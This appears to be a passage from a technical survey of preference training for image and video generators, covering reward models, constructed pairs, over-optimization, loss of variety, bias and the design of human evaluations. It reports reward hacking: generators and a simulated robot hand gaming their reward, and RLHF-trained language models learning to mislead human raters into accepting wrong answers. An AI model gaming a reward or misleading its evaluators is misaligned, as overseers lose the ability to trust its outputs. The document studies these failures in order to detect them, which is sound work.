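Constructed pairs can also train a reward model to detect the wrong differences. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) warns that pairs made by inserting errors often generalize poorly, because the reward model learns to recognize the editing. A model trained on pairs of real and generated videos might learn to recognize camera noise. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) avoids such visual clues by keeping the same picture and changing its caption. For example,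 a picture of a red cube to the left of a blue sphere could appear once with the correct caption and once with a caption that puts the cube on the right. *Reward Lightning* (2026) combines constructed and human labels. It automatically labels real videos as better than generated ones, and videos made in many steps as better than those made in few. Five professional annotators provide the other labels.

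### A video judge trained without human preferences

Constructed pairs can also train a machine judge, which then scores the generator's new outputs. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) made a worse version of each generated video in one of eight ways. They shuffled segments, held frames to create stutter, regenerated the motion between fixed frames, changed one detail of the prompt, or cut the denoising steps from 50 to 8. The other three methods used a weaker generator. They made 20,000 pairs of each kind, for a total of 160,000 training pairs, without human preference labels.

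They trained a reward model on these constructed pairs, starting from the same 2-billion-parameter network as VideoReward, a reward model trained on a larger set of human labels. They made a third reward model by training VideoReward further on the constructed pairs. They then used each of the three to train a separate copy of the same video generator with GRPO.

In the human study, raters compared the three trained generators in pairs on 80 new prompts, which gave 240 comparisons. They judged these in three rounds, with the order and sides randomized, and made 720 choices without ties. Each generator appeared in 480 of the choices.

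| Reward model's training data | Wins out of 480 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs only | 266 | 55.4% |
| Human labels, then constructed pairs | 246 | 51.2% |
| Human labels only (VideoReward) | 208 | 43.3% |

These shares combine each generator's results against both rivals. The generator trained without human preference labels beat VideoReward's in 56.2% of their 240 head-to-head choices. That lead is modest, the choices cover only 80 prompts, and agreement between rounds was low, at 59.4%. The study is good evidence that constructed pairs can match human labels for this purpose, but weaker evidence that they are better. It left out the original generator, so it doesn't show how much people would notice the improvement from training.

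One reason for the result may be that a judge trained on human comparisons between different generators can learn to recognize good generators without learning what makes a video good. On three public test sets, a simple rule based only on which generators made the two videos predicted 74% to 78% of the human preferences, more than VideoReward did. Five of the eight changes use the same generator for both videos, so the generator's identity gives no clue about which video is better.

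### What people still have to judge

Li and colleagues still needed people to check that viewers could see each change and preferred the intended video. Raters judged 45 pairs for each of the eight changes, plus eight pairs of identical videos as controls, and agreed with the intended label on 347 of 360 pairs. Agreement was lowest, at 84%, for videos made with fewer denoising steps. Perfect agreement on 45 pairs makes it likely that the true rate is above 93%, so a small check can validate thousands of labels. People also chose which faults to construct and compared the finished generators. A judge cannot learn from these eight changes which of two well-made videos has the more appealing style.

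Existing machine judges can miss faults obvious to people. When Li and colleagues shuffled a video's segments, raters always preferred the original. VideoReward chose it 60.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, chose it 58.9% of the time. Training on constructed pairs raised accuracy to 84.9% on new videos with the same kind of fault.

For still images, machine labels can work well. The developers of Diffusion-DPO, which is covered in the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), got comparable results from human and AI-made labels. AI-made labels often come from scoring models trained on human comparisons, so they reuse human judgment. *PosterReward* (2026), a paper on graphic design, warns that models ranking several images at once can favour certain positions in the list. Developers can detect this by repeating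 the question with the images in a different order.

Machine judges are most useful for narrow questions. *OSPO* (2025) scores images using a series of questions about whether they match the prompt. It discards a pair if the preferred image scores too low overall or the rejected one passes every question. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model on about 5 million human votes, but adds separate scores for missing and unwanted content because the votes don't explicitly measure how well an image follows its prompt.

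Models can also reduce the human work without replacing it. SAM 3D uses an automatic first pass over 50 candidates before raters see any. Seed1.5-VL shows annotators a reward model's ranking as a starting point, which saves time but may lead them to repeat the model's mistakes.

Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CropReward*, instead used disagreement among models to set how many people labelled each pair. Five models first judged each of 106,995 pairs of image crops. When they were unanimous, two people labelled the pair. People supplied every final label. Having two people label the unanimous pairs is a sensible precaution against faults that all the models miss.

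## How the training fails and how to test the result

Training on comparisons can raise a generator's reward score while its outputs get worse, become more alike, or suit only some of the people who will see them. Raters may also prefer outputs that look right but are wrong. To catch these problems, developers need to have new raters compare outputs for new prompts, and to measure how varied the outputs are and how well they match the prompts, as well as the win rate.

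### Scores that rise while quality falls

*Over-optimization* means raising the reward model's score past the point where people find the outputs better. It happens because the score is only an estimate. Suppose a picture's score r is its real quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. Among pictures with score r, the average quality is

r · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of the quality and the error. If they are equal, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Training makes this worse, because it moves the generator towards pictures unlike those that people compared, where the errors are larger. Quality can then fall while the score keeps rising.

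Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small image model Janus-Pro-1B in separate runs with several rewards. Training on the HPSv2 preference score raised that score and a measure of beauty but worsened object placement and prompt match, and the measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector improved placement but lowered preference scores. Combining the two gave steadier gains, although the pictures were still oversaturated. Every run produced warped objects, duplicated limbs or blends such as a human body with a bear's head.

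The researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which one had a fault such as a third arm and the other did not. HPSv2 scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, with 133 right, 62 wrong and 7 ties. Training a generator on these scores therefore penalizes such faults only slightly.

The proposed remedy is a second reward based on a vision-language model's answer to the question of whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. A program refined the wording of the question using about 200 example pictures, and the resulting scorer got 161 of the 202 pairs right. Adding it to HPSv2 raised realism on WISE, an image benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the beauty score from 0.61 to 0.55. The untrained model's realism was 0.36, so training on HPSv2 alone had also raised the realism score, despite the artifacts.

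In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), image quality collapsed early, around step 160, with severe oversaturation, while the HPSv2 score was still rising. The paper attributes this to GRPO magnifying tiny score differences within a group, so its method instead rewards each image for how it compares with the others in the group. Stopping training early also helps, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this doesn't remove the cause.

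Some exploits produce attractive images, which makes them harder to spot. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an example in which a generator trained on HPSv3 was given a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still scored highly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* includes a penalty for exploits its developers have already observed. It also randomly alters brightness, contrast and saturation while training its reward model, so that the score depends less on them.

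For a small team, the simplest safeguard is to save a copy of the generator at regular intervals and have people compare the outputs of successive copies. When people stop preferring the newer copy's outputs, the team should keep the older copy, however well the newer one scores.

### Matching the reward to the generator

A reward model can also fail because it was trained on outputs unlike those it has to score. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for single attributes, such as an oil-painting style. The method starts with real pictures labelled as having the attribute or not, rather than with pairwise comparisons.

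1. The generator makes pairs of pictures from the same prompt and the same starting noise, with the attribute requested in only one of them. These pairs mark out what this generator produces with and without the attribute.
2. A program measures how close each real picture is to the generated ones. It gives the nearby pictures a larger role in training and removes ambiguous ones, which lack the attribute but resemble only the pictures generated with it.
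3. For pictures that have the attribute, the program finds others with similar subjects and scenes that lack it. This stops the reward model from treating, say, a harbour as evidence of an oil painting.
4. The reward model trains on both groups, along with some more distant pictures for breadth.

Training on this reward raised an automatic measure of muscular build from 51.8 to 62.9. Training on a reward model fitted to the original labels, without the sorting, raised it to 57.3. For a faded vintage look, skipping step 3 worked slightly better. The researchers used the same automatic measure to choose which copy of each generator to keep and to report the results, though on different prompts, so the absolute gains may be slightly overstated.

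They also put a ceiling on the reward. The raw score R becomes

−η · ln(1 + e^((T − R)/η))

where T is a target taken from the scores of real examples and η sets how gradually the reward levels off. With T at 3 and η at 1, an extra point of raw score is worth about 0.95 when R is 0, 0.5 when R is 3, and 0.05 when R is 6. The generator gains almost nothing by going far beyond what real examples score.

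In a test on anime-style video, maximizing the raw score raised the style measure from 59.3 to 69.5 and VideoScore2, an automatic quality score, from 3.88 to 3.91. With the ceiling, they rose to 68.7 and 4.00. Both versions scored lower than the original model on VBench, another automatic video test, but the version with the ceiling dropped less. GRPO ordinarily divides by the group's standard deviation, which would largely undo the ceiling, so Weng and colleagues divide by a number that stays fixed within each training stage.

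### Glossy pictures and lost variety

If the reward model overrates glossy pictures, training can make nearly all of the generator's pictures glossy, just as they became garish in the earlier example when the KL penalty was weak. The generator also loses fine texture and other styles.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this on FLUX. They wrote 3,200 prompts requesting particular kinds of face, art styles, arrangements of objects, and lighting or colour. They then trained FLUX on the HPS-v2.1 preference score using several methods, including their own, D²-Align.

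| | FLUX before training | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (the training reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 | 0.246 |
| GenEval (prompt match) | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Range of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
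| Variety of tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of its range of art styles while its training score rose by 18%. PickScore, a second preference score, hardly changed, so a team that checked only that score would have missed the loss. People could see it when twenty evaluators chose which of five models best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

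D²-Align corrects the reward before training the generator on it. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward model's score for a glossy picture, so D²-Align replaces that hand-picked word with a learned adjustment to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the reward model. D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for the two GRPO methods, so some of its advantage may come from shorter training. But adding the same correction to DanceGRPO raised its beauty score by 4.7% and its prompt match by 6.1%, which suggests that the correction itself helps.

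DPO has the same problem. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how much pictures made from the same prompt differed. Throughout training, they varied less with standard DPO than with the paper's own method, and the gap widened. Chen and colleagues, who developed RealAlign, also link training on pairs to smoother pictures, and training on a reward model to a more uniform style.

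A win rate can't show whether a model's outputs have become less varied, because each comparison includes only one output from each model. A model that produced the same excellent portrait for every seed could win every time. To measure variety, developers should generate perhaps eight outputs for each of 100 prompts, calculate the average difference between outputs for the same prompt, and compare it with the reference model's average. If variety has fallen, they can strengthen the KL penalty, stop training earlier or correct the reward.

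### One group's taste for everyone

A reward model trained on one group's choices pushes the generative model toward that group's taste for every user. This shows up as changes that users didn't ask for in their prompts, such as subjects becoming younger or lighter-skinned.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) optimized images for several reward models and checked traits that the prompts didn't specify. It found more sexualized images and a shift towards particular groups. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports figures from a similar audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues. Optimizing for PickScore raised the rate of sexual or other unsafe images by 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects. With ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the subjects labelled Black before optimization were labelled White afterwards.

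The same paper argues that earlier audits did not separate a person's traits from other differences between pictures, so a reward model might be responding to cleaner images rather than to the group shown. If the generator draws some groups badly, new raters will not help. But the shift is a problem for a user whose prompt did not specify the subject's race, whatever the cause.

Developers can test a reward model for such bias by scoring pictures of people of different genders and ethnicities doing the same activity. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, did this for image reward models, using activities such as baking. If the average score differs between groups, training will probably push the generator toward the higher-scoring groups.

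AI judges used in place of people still match some groups' tastes more closely than others'. *AesBiasBench* (2025) compared the judgments of 19 models with those of different groups of people, and 17 were closest to women's preferences. When rating pictures for beauty, nearly all the models most closely matched university-educated women aged 22 to 25.

The best protection is to recruit raters who resemble the intended users, record which group each rater belongs to, and report win rates by group. If the groups disagree, as in the earlier example of minimalist and ornate posters, letting users choose a style would serve them better than a single reward.

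### Outputs that only look right

Non-expert raters judge what they can see, so a model can learn to look successful without doing the task. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of work by Christiano and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

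The same thing happens with text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Although nobody had set out to train a deceptive model, training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and by 18 on programming problems.

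A subtler version occurs with pictures of faces, when people mistake an attractive subject for a better-made image. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces presented as AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Even between the two photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. The effect was smaller when the instructions asked only about image quality instead of aesthetic preference, but it persisted. Attractiveness may not explain all of it, because good lighting could make both a face and a photograph seem better.

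Reward models show the same bias. The researchers used a program to change one feature at a time in 100 face pictures. Of 40 features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS, another preference model. CLIP, which has no preference training, did not show this pattern. When the researchers adjusted the starting noise of an image model to raise its HPSv2.1 score for "a photo of an unattractive face", predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the higher-scoring picture no longer matched the prompt.

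Mannering and colleagues found that subtracting the part of the score that attractiveness predicts can remove much of the bias. For HPSv3 scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, this cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09.

An output is exposed to this failure when it has to do something that raters can't check by looking or listening. Decorative pictures are fairly safe, since looking good is most of their purpose. The following are not:

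- *3D objects.* A chair can look solid in a rendering but have gaps in its surface that make it impossible to print.
- *Human movement.* A walk can look smooth on screen although a robot copying it would fall over.
- *Video.* Water can pour convincingly from a jug whose level never drops.
- *Speech.* A voice can pronounce a foreign name fluently and wrongly.
- *Diagrams.* An anatomical drawing can be beautifully shaded and have a bone missing.

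Proteins are an extreme case, because hardly anyone can judge one by eye. *FestDPO* therefore used no human raters in one of its protein experiments. One program designed an amino-acid sequence for each generated structure, and another predicted how that sequence would fold. The preferred structure in each pair was the one closer to its predicted fold.

Where no such calculation exists, developers can show raters more, such as a second camera angle or a rotating view, or give them more time. They should also have an expert check a sample of the outputs that raters preferred. They can also measure how often ordinary raters accept outputs that the expert knows to be faulty. If that share rises after training, the generator's mistakes have become harder for raters to notice.

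### Scorers that grade their own training

Testing is circular when the scorers that labelled the training pairs also grade the result. If a scorer overrates gloss, training adds gloss and raises the test score. The automatic win rates that Hu and colleagues reported for their Nash-equilibrium method have this weakness.

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by training on one measure (whether software can read the requested text in a picture) and testing with scorers not used in training. Different scorers can still share a bias, as four preference models did with attractive faces, so the best automatic check measures a different kind of quality. In the FLUX experiment, for example, GenEval's object checks revealed damage that PickScore did not detect.

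### Running a test with people

The final test should compare the trained generator with the version from just before preference training and with the strongest practical alternative, such as the same model fine-tuned on good examples.

1. Set aside several hundred prompts before training starts, and don't use them to choose settings or decide when to stop. Include unusual styles and requests for plain or unattractive subjects.
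2. Make one output per model for each prompt, using the normal settings, and don't replace bad ones.
3. Hide the models' names and randomize which output comes first. If raters choose the left-hand picture 55% of the time when two are equally good, a model that always appears on the left gets a 55% win rate for nothing. Swapping sides for half the judgments cancels this out.
4. Recruit raters who did not label the training data. The earlier raters may have learned the developers' rules, and the generator has been trained to please them in particular.
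5. Ask which output is better overall, allowing ties. Then ask separately which one matches the prompt better and whether either has an obvious fault.
6. Measure variety on separate sets of outputs.
7. Publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and decide how to count ties before seeing them.

The human test in *Manifold Drift* followed some of this advice, with separate questions about text accuracy and visual quality and an option to declare a tie. But it used only 30 prompts and one judge, who was one of the paper's authors.

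### Reading a win rate

A *win rate* from a limited number of comparisons is only an estimate. If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If one model wins 60 of 100 comparisons against another, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 50% to 70%, so the models could be almost equally good. At the same win rate, the interval would be about 42% to 78% with 30 comparisons and 57% to 63% with 1,000. If the true win rate is 55%, a team needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that it differs from 50%.

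The formula assumes independent answers, and ten answers about one pair of pictures are not independent. If m people judge each prompt and their answers have a correlation of ρ, n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ten raters judge each of 100 prompts and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 357 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval around a 60% win rate then widens to between 55% and 65%. Adding prompts therefore helps more than adding raters to the same prompts.

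Ties can change the result more than sampling error does. Here are two possible outcomes of 100 comparisons.

| Wins | Losses | Ties | Ties dropped | Ties as half a win | Ties as no win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 60% | 57.5% | 45% |
| 12 | 8 | 80 | 60% | 52% | 12% |

Dropping ties gives a 60% win rate in both cases, although most people in the second case saw no difference. It also leaves only 20 comparisons, with an interval from about 39% to 81%. Counting a tie as half a win is the better default, as long as the number of ties is reported with the result.

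Raters in the *FestDPO* human study often disagreed about individual pictures but agreed on which method was best overall. Fifteen people rated four anonymous pictures for each of 80 prompts from 1 to 5, once for prompt match and once for beauty, which gave 9,600 ratings. The average rank correlation between two raters was 0.35 for prompt match and 0.32 for beauty, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so one person's ratings were a poor guide to another's. All 15 still gave FestDPO's pictures the highest average on both questions, because individual differences largely cancelled out over 80 prompts.

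FestDPO's win rates against the three other models were 76% to 84% for prompt match and 72% to 81% for beauty. Ties must have been common on a five-point scale, and the paper doesn't say how they were counted. The raters were collaborators, lab members and friends of the researchers. They probably had more in common than random users would, so the public's tastes may differ even more.

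## Results for images and video

People usually judge the outputs of image and video generators to be better after preference training. In human evaluations from two video projects, the trained models won between 64% and 75% of comparisons against the same models before preference training, counting ties as half a win. The evidence for images is weaker because many of the best-known figures are automatic scores from models that predict human preferences.

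### The first image results

Three image methods from 2023 shaped most of the later work. Kimin Lee and colleagues published *Aligning Text-to-Image Models Using Human Feedback* in February. Liu and colleagues classify its method as reward-weighted regression, a weighted form of imitation. The ImageReward team then introduced ReFL, and Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO.

ReFL and Diffusion-DPO are still in use. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used ReFL for its 2025 image and video models, and researchers still compare new methods with the Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL that the method's developers released.

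### Imitation, DPO and DMPO on the same pairs

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) made one such comparison in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. They trained SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 851,293 pairs without ties in the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which cover 58,960 prompts. They compared imitation of the preferred pictures, Diffusion-DPO and their own method, DMPO.

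DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implied scores widens. DMPO gives the gap a target instead. If P is the chance of winning that the generator's implied scores give to the preferred picture, the loss is

P ln [P / (1 − α)] + (1 − P) ln [(1 − P) / α]

With α at 0.01, the loss is smallest when P is 99%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6. Widening the gap further raises the loss.

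All the figures in this table are automatic scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts. "Aesthetics" is a separate model's rating of beauty.

| | SDXL: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: aesthetics | SD 1.5: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.51 | 0.2203 | 5.99 | −0.15 |
| Imitation | 0.58 | 0.2224 | 5.92 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.76 | 0.2256 | 5.99 | 0.08 |
| DMPO | 0.86 | 0.2264 | 5.94 | 0.54 |

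On SDXL, DPO raised the ImageReward score more than three times as much as imitation did. The model therefore seems to have learned something useful from the rejected pictures. None of the methods raised the aesthetics score on these prompts.

DMPO's lead over DPO is less certain. ImageReward scored DMPO's picture above the original model's on 69.8% of prompts, and DPO's on 69.0%. PickScore scored DMPO's picture above DPO's only 51.5% of the time. Li and colleagues also chose the best-performing version from their own training but used the Diffusion-DPO model as released.

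The order changes on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where imitation did far better than DPO, probably because of where the pictures came from. Many Pick-a-Pic images came from an early version of SDXL or from Dreamlike, an improved version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even the rejected pictures from these models may be better than what the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 can make, so it improves by imitating them. SDXL has much less to gain from copying them, and in the Linear-DPO experiments described earlier, imitation even lowered its preference scores.

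Li and colleagues also ran a human study, but only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the SDXL ranking has not been checked by human judges. They took 100 prompts and paired DMPO's pictures with those from the original model and four other training methods. Two or three people judged each pair, making 1,500 judgments in all. The judges chose which picture they preferred for the prompt, which looked better regardless of the prompt, and which matched the prompt better. DMPO beat every alternative on all three questions. With 100 prompts per pairing, each win rate is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points.

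DMPO may also reduce variety. In a toy experiment, the researchers drew preferred points from two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4. The model trained with DPO spread its samples fairly evenly between the clusters, while the one trained with DMPO gathered them around the larger cluster. The researchers consider this an advantage because the model concentrates on what people like most. But if the clusters were the minimalist and ornate posters from the earlier example, the 40% of people who love ornate posters would get fewer of them, and the scores in the table would not show this.

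### What preference training added to Seedream and FLUX

ByteDance published a human evaluation of its image model Seedream 3.0 with and without the preference stage. This is more useful for measuring the effect of preference training than the usual comparison between a finished model and its rivals, which also differ in data, size and other factors.

The test appears in Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, which describes a reward model that compares pictures instead of scoring them one at a time. It is a vision-language model that receives the prompt, two pictures and instructions on what to look for, and answers whether the second picture is better. The reward is the probability that it gives to the answer "yes". Training works as follows:

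1. The fine-tuned generator makes up to 16 pictures for a prompt.
2. The reward model compares them in pairs, and the best ones become reference pictures.
3. The generator makes a new picture, and ReFL adjusts it to raise the probability that the new picture beats the references.

Better references raised the prompt-match score, which was 83.6 with the two best of 16 pictures as references and 80.6 with the two worst.

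Human evaluators checked whether images generated from 240 prompts showed the key elements each prompt asked for, with a maximum score of 100. The researchers tested reward models of five sizes on Seedream and on the open model FLUX. They also measured each reward model's accuracy on more than 4,000 human comparisons from the ImageReward and HPS datasets.

| Reward model | Accuracy on those comparisons | FLUX: prompt match | Seedream 3.0: prompt match |
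|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Preference training raised Seedream's score by 10.7 points, a large gain that moved it from behind Qwen-Image and Google's Imagen 3 to ahead of both. Wu, Gao and colleagues list those two models at 77 and 79 on the same scale. With the smallest reward model, Seedream gained only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance over 240 prompts. FLUX got most of its improvement from the two smallest reward models and little from the larger ones.

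These figures are limited evidence because ByteDance evaluated its own product and the evaluators judged only how well the pictures matched the prompt, not whether they became more attractive. The main text also omits the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. The written reasons used in that training came from another model, Seed1.5-VL, and training on them raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6 with the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

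### VideoReward and Flow-DPO

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* gives the fullest public account of the process for video. Liu and colleagues collected 16,000 prompts, used 12 models to generate 108,000 videos of three to six seconds each, and formed 182,000 pairs of videos made by different models for the same prompt.

Three professional annotators compared each pair of videos on visual quality, motion quality and prompt match, choosing one video or declaring a tie on each criterion. They also gave every video a score from 1 to 5, so the researchers could train one reward model on scores and another on comparisons from the same people. The 2017 experiments with robots and games had no human scores, so they could not test the two methods against each other. On videos from recent generators, the reward model trained on comparisons predicted 72.6% of untied overall preferences,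 and the one trained on scores predicted 70.2%. The difference was larger for motion quality, where the comparison model reached 73.5% and the score model 65.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to small differences that annotators can see in a direct comparison even when they would give both videos the same score.

The final reward model, VideoReward, handles ties with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that A wins is

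P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ · e^(r_B))

The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The researchers set θ to 5, so two videos with equal scores tie 67% of the time. If A scores 0.8 higher, A wins 31% of the time, B wins 8%, and they tie 61%. A's chance of winning exceeds 50% only when the gap is more than about 1.6. The ordinary model often gave tied videos quite different scores, whereas this one places them close together. Modeling ties raised accuracy on visual quality from 52.3% to 60.5% when the test included ties, and hardly changed accuracy on untied pairs.

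VideoReward also computes its visual and motion scores from the video alone, because a network that processes both the video and the prompt before scoring can give the same video a different visual-quality score when the prompt changes. Only the prompt-match score uses the prompt.

The researchers then trained an internal flow model with 1 billion parameters. They did not use the human choices directly at this stage. VideoReward relabelled the training pairs, and the video with the higher average over the three qualities became the preferred one. They compared four ways of training on these labels:

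- imitation of the preferred videos
- Flow-RWR, a version of reward-weighted regression for flow models
- Flow-DPO with a weight that shrinks at the noisiest steps
- Flow-DPO with a constant weight

The win rates below are also automatic. Each is the share of prompts in the public VideoGen-Eval set for which VideoReward scored the trained model's video above the original model's. VBench is an independent automatic test.

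| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.19 |
| Imitation | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.31 |
| Flow-RWR | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, shrinking weight | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant weight | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.41 |

Only Flow-DPO with a constant weight improved all three qualities. The version with a shrinking weight scored best on motion, but it had exploited the reward model, and its videos matched their prompts much less often. Imitation improved motion, but its videos matched their prompts slightly less well.

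Because VideoReward both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, the table compares the methods fairly but is poor evidence of what people would prefer. The researchers therefore had people compare Flow-DPO with the original model. Two annotators judged each case, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers chart the results but state in the text only that people's judgments confirmed the automatic findings.

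Flow-DPO had a 73% win rate for prompt match on a set of harder prompts with complicated content. Training on prompt match alone raised this to 85%, but slightly lowered the rate on the easier VideoGen-Eval prompts. Combining goals seems to reduce prompt match mainly when the prompt is difficult.

They also tried steering the original model during generation, without training it. At each step, a small reward model scores the noisy, half-finished video, and the derivatives of that score are used to nudge the video towards a higher one. Users can choose how much weight to give visual quality, motion and prompt match. With all the weight on prompt match, the automatic win rates were 61% for visual quality, 46% for motion and 70% for prompt match. With the weight split between visual quality and motion, they were 86% for visual quality, 93% for motion and 27% for prompt match. Leaving prompt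 match out of the reward is therefore likely to make it worse.

Liu and colleagues report that long training with Flow-DPO badly damaged video quality even as the targeted qualities improved. They limited the damage by training only a small set of added parameters. They also report that VideoReward sometimes kept giving high scores when people saw a clear decline. The training pairs may contribute to this, since IsoVRBench found that a reward model trained on videos from different generators can learn to recognize the generators.

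### Production video models

*Seedance 1.0* (2025) is ByteDance's report on a video model that the company has since replaced. Annotators picked the best and worst of several videos on one quality at a time, and the best video could not be inferior to the worst on any other quality. This rule excludes pairs in which the better-looking video wins despite matching the prompt less well. One reward model scored prompt match and the stability of shapes, a second scored motion, and a third scored the beauty of individual frames.

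ByteDance trained the generator with reward backpropagation, which the team reports was more efficient and effective than DPO, PPO or GRPO. This is surprising because the same approach lowered an independent measure of image quality in the experiments with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX. ByteDance alternated between improving the generator and updating the reward models, which may explain the difference, since each update can correct reward-model flaws that the generator has begun to exploit.

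In mid-2025, Seedance 1.0 led the public video rankings of the testing company Artificial Analysis, where visitors choose between videos from anonymous models. It scored 1,314 points for text-to-video, compared with 1,253 for Google's Veo 3, and 1,365 against 1,240 for image-to-video. These gaps correspond to winning about 59% and 67% of direct comparisons. The scores reflect the whole system, and the training and evaluation sections of the Seedance report give no separate human evaluation results for the preference-training stage.

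Wu, Gao and colleagues supply one for prompt match. They report a margin based on judgments of "good", "same" and "bad":

margin = (good − bad) / (good + same + bad)

On a test set of 300 prompts, preference training with the smallest reward model gave Seedance a margin (the share of wins minus the share of losses) of 28% over the fine-tuned version. Counting ties as half a win, that is a win rate of (1 + 0.28) / 2, or 64%. The largest reward model raised the margin to 49%, a win rate of about 75%. For videos that start from a picture, the margin was 29% with the smallest reward model and 47% with the largest.

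Xue and colleagues used the same kind of judgment in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*. They trained an internal model with GRPO and four reward models. To save computation, they added fresh randomness to each prompt's videos at only one denoising step and kept the other steps deterministic. Preference training improved the overall result by 31%, which corresponds to a win rate of about 65% if they calculated the margin the same way. Visual and motion quality improved most. Prompt match improved only modestly, which the researchers attribute to their reward model's limited accuracy. They don't report the number of comparisons or separate figures for the three qualities.

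They also trained a language model, again with GRPO, to rewrite users' prompts before they reach the generator. This added another 20% to the overall result without changing the generator. For a small team that cannot afford to train a video model, rewriting prompts may be the better first step.

### Video with sound

Videos with sound can have faults that neither a video judge nor an audio judge can detect alone, such as cheerful music over a funeral. For *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected 10,300 human comparisons of videos with sound, covering about 9,000 prompts. Annotators chose the better clip and marked which qualities had decided their choice.

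In 9,146 of the comparisons, both clips came from the same model with different seeds, so they were close in quality. In a trial with 200 such pairs, the choices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched those of human annotators only 60% of the time, compared with 80% on pairs from models of clearly different quality. The researchers therefore used Gemini's choices for pairs with a clear quality difference and human choices for the close ones. They also had Gemini write explanations for the close pairs, but kept only the 4,436 that agreed with both the annotators' choice and their reasons.

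The resulting judge predicted 66.0% of human choices on new pairs of the close kind and 63.4% on pairs from commercial models absent from its training data. Its accuracy across the whole test was 68.4%, compared with between 50% and 57% for seven existing automatic measures.

Huang and colleagues then used the judge to train LTX-2, an open model that generates video and sound together. They kept the reinforcement learning method of an earlier project, OmniNFT, so the two trained models differed mainly in their reward. OmniNFT's reward was a collection of separate automatic measures. Twenty people each chose the best of three clips for 200 prompts, making 4,000 choices in total.

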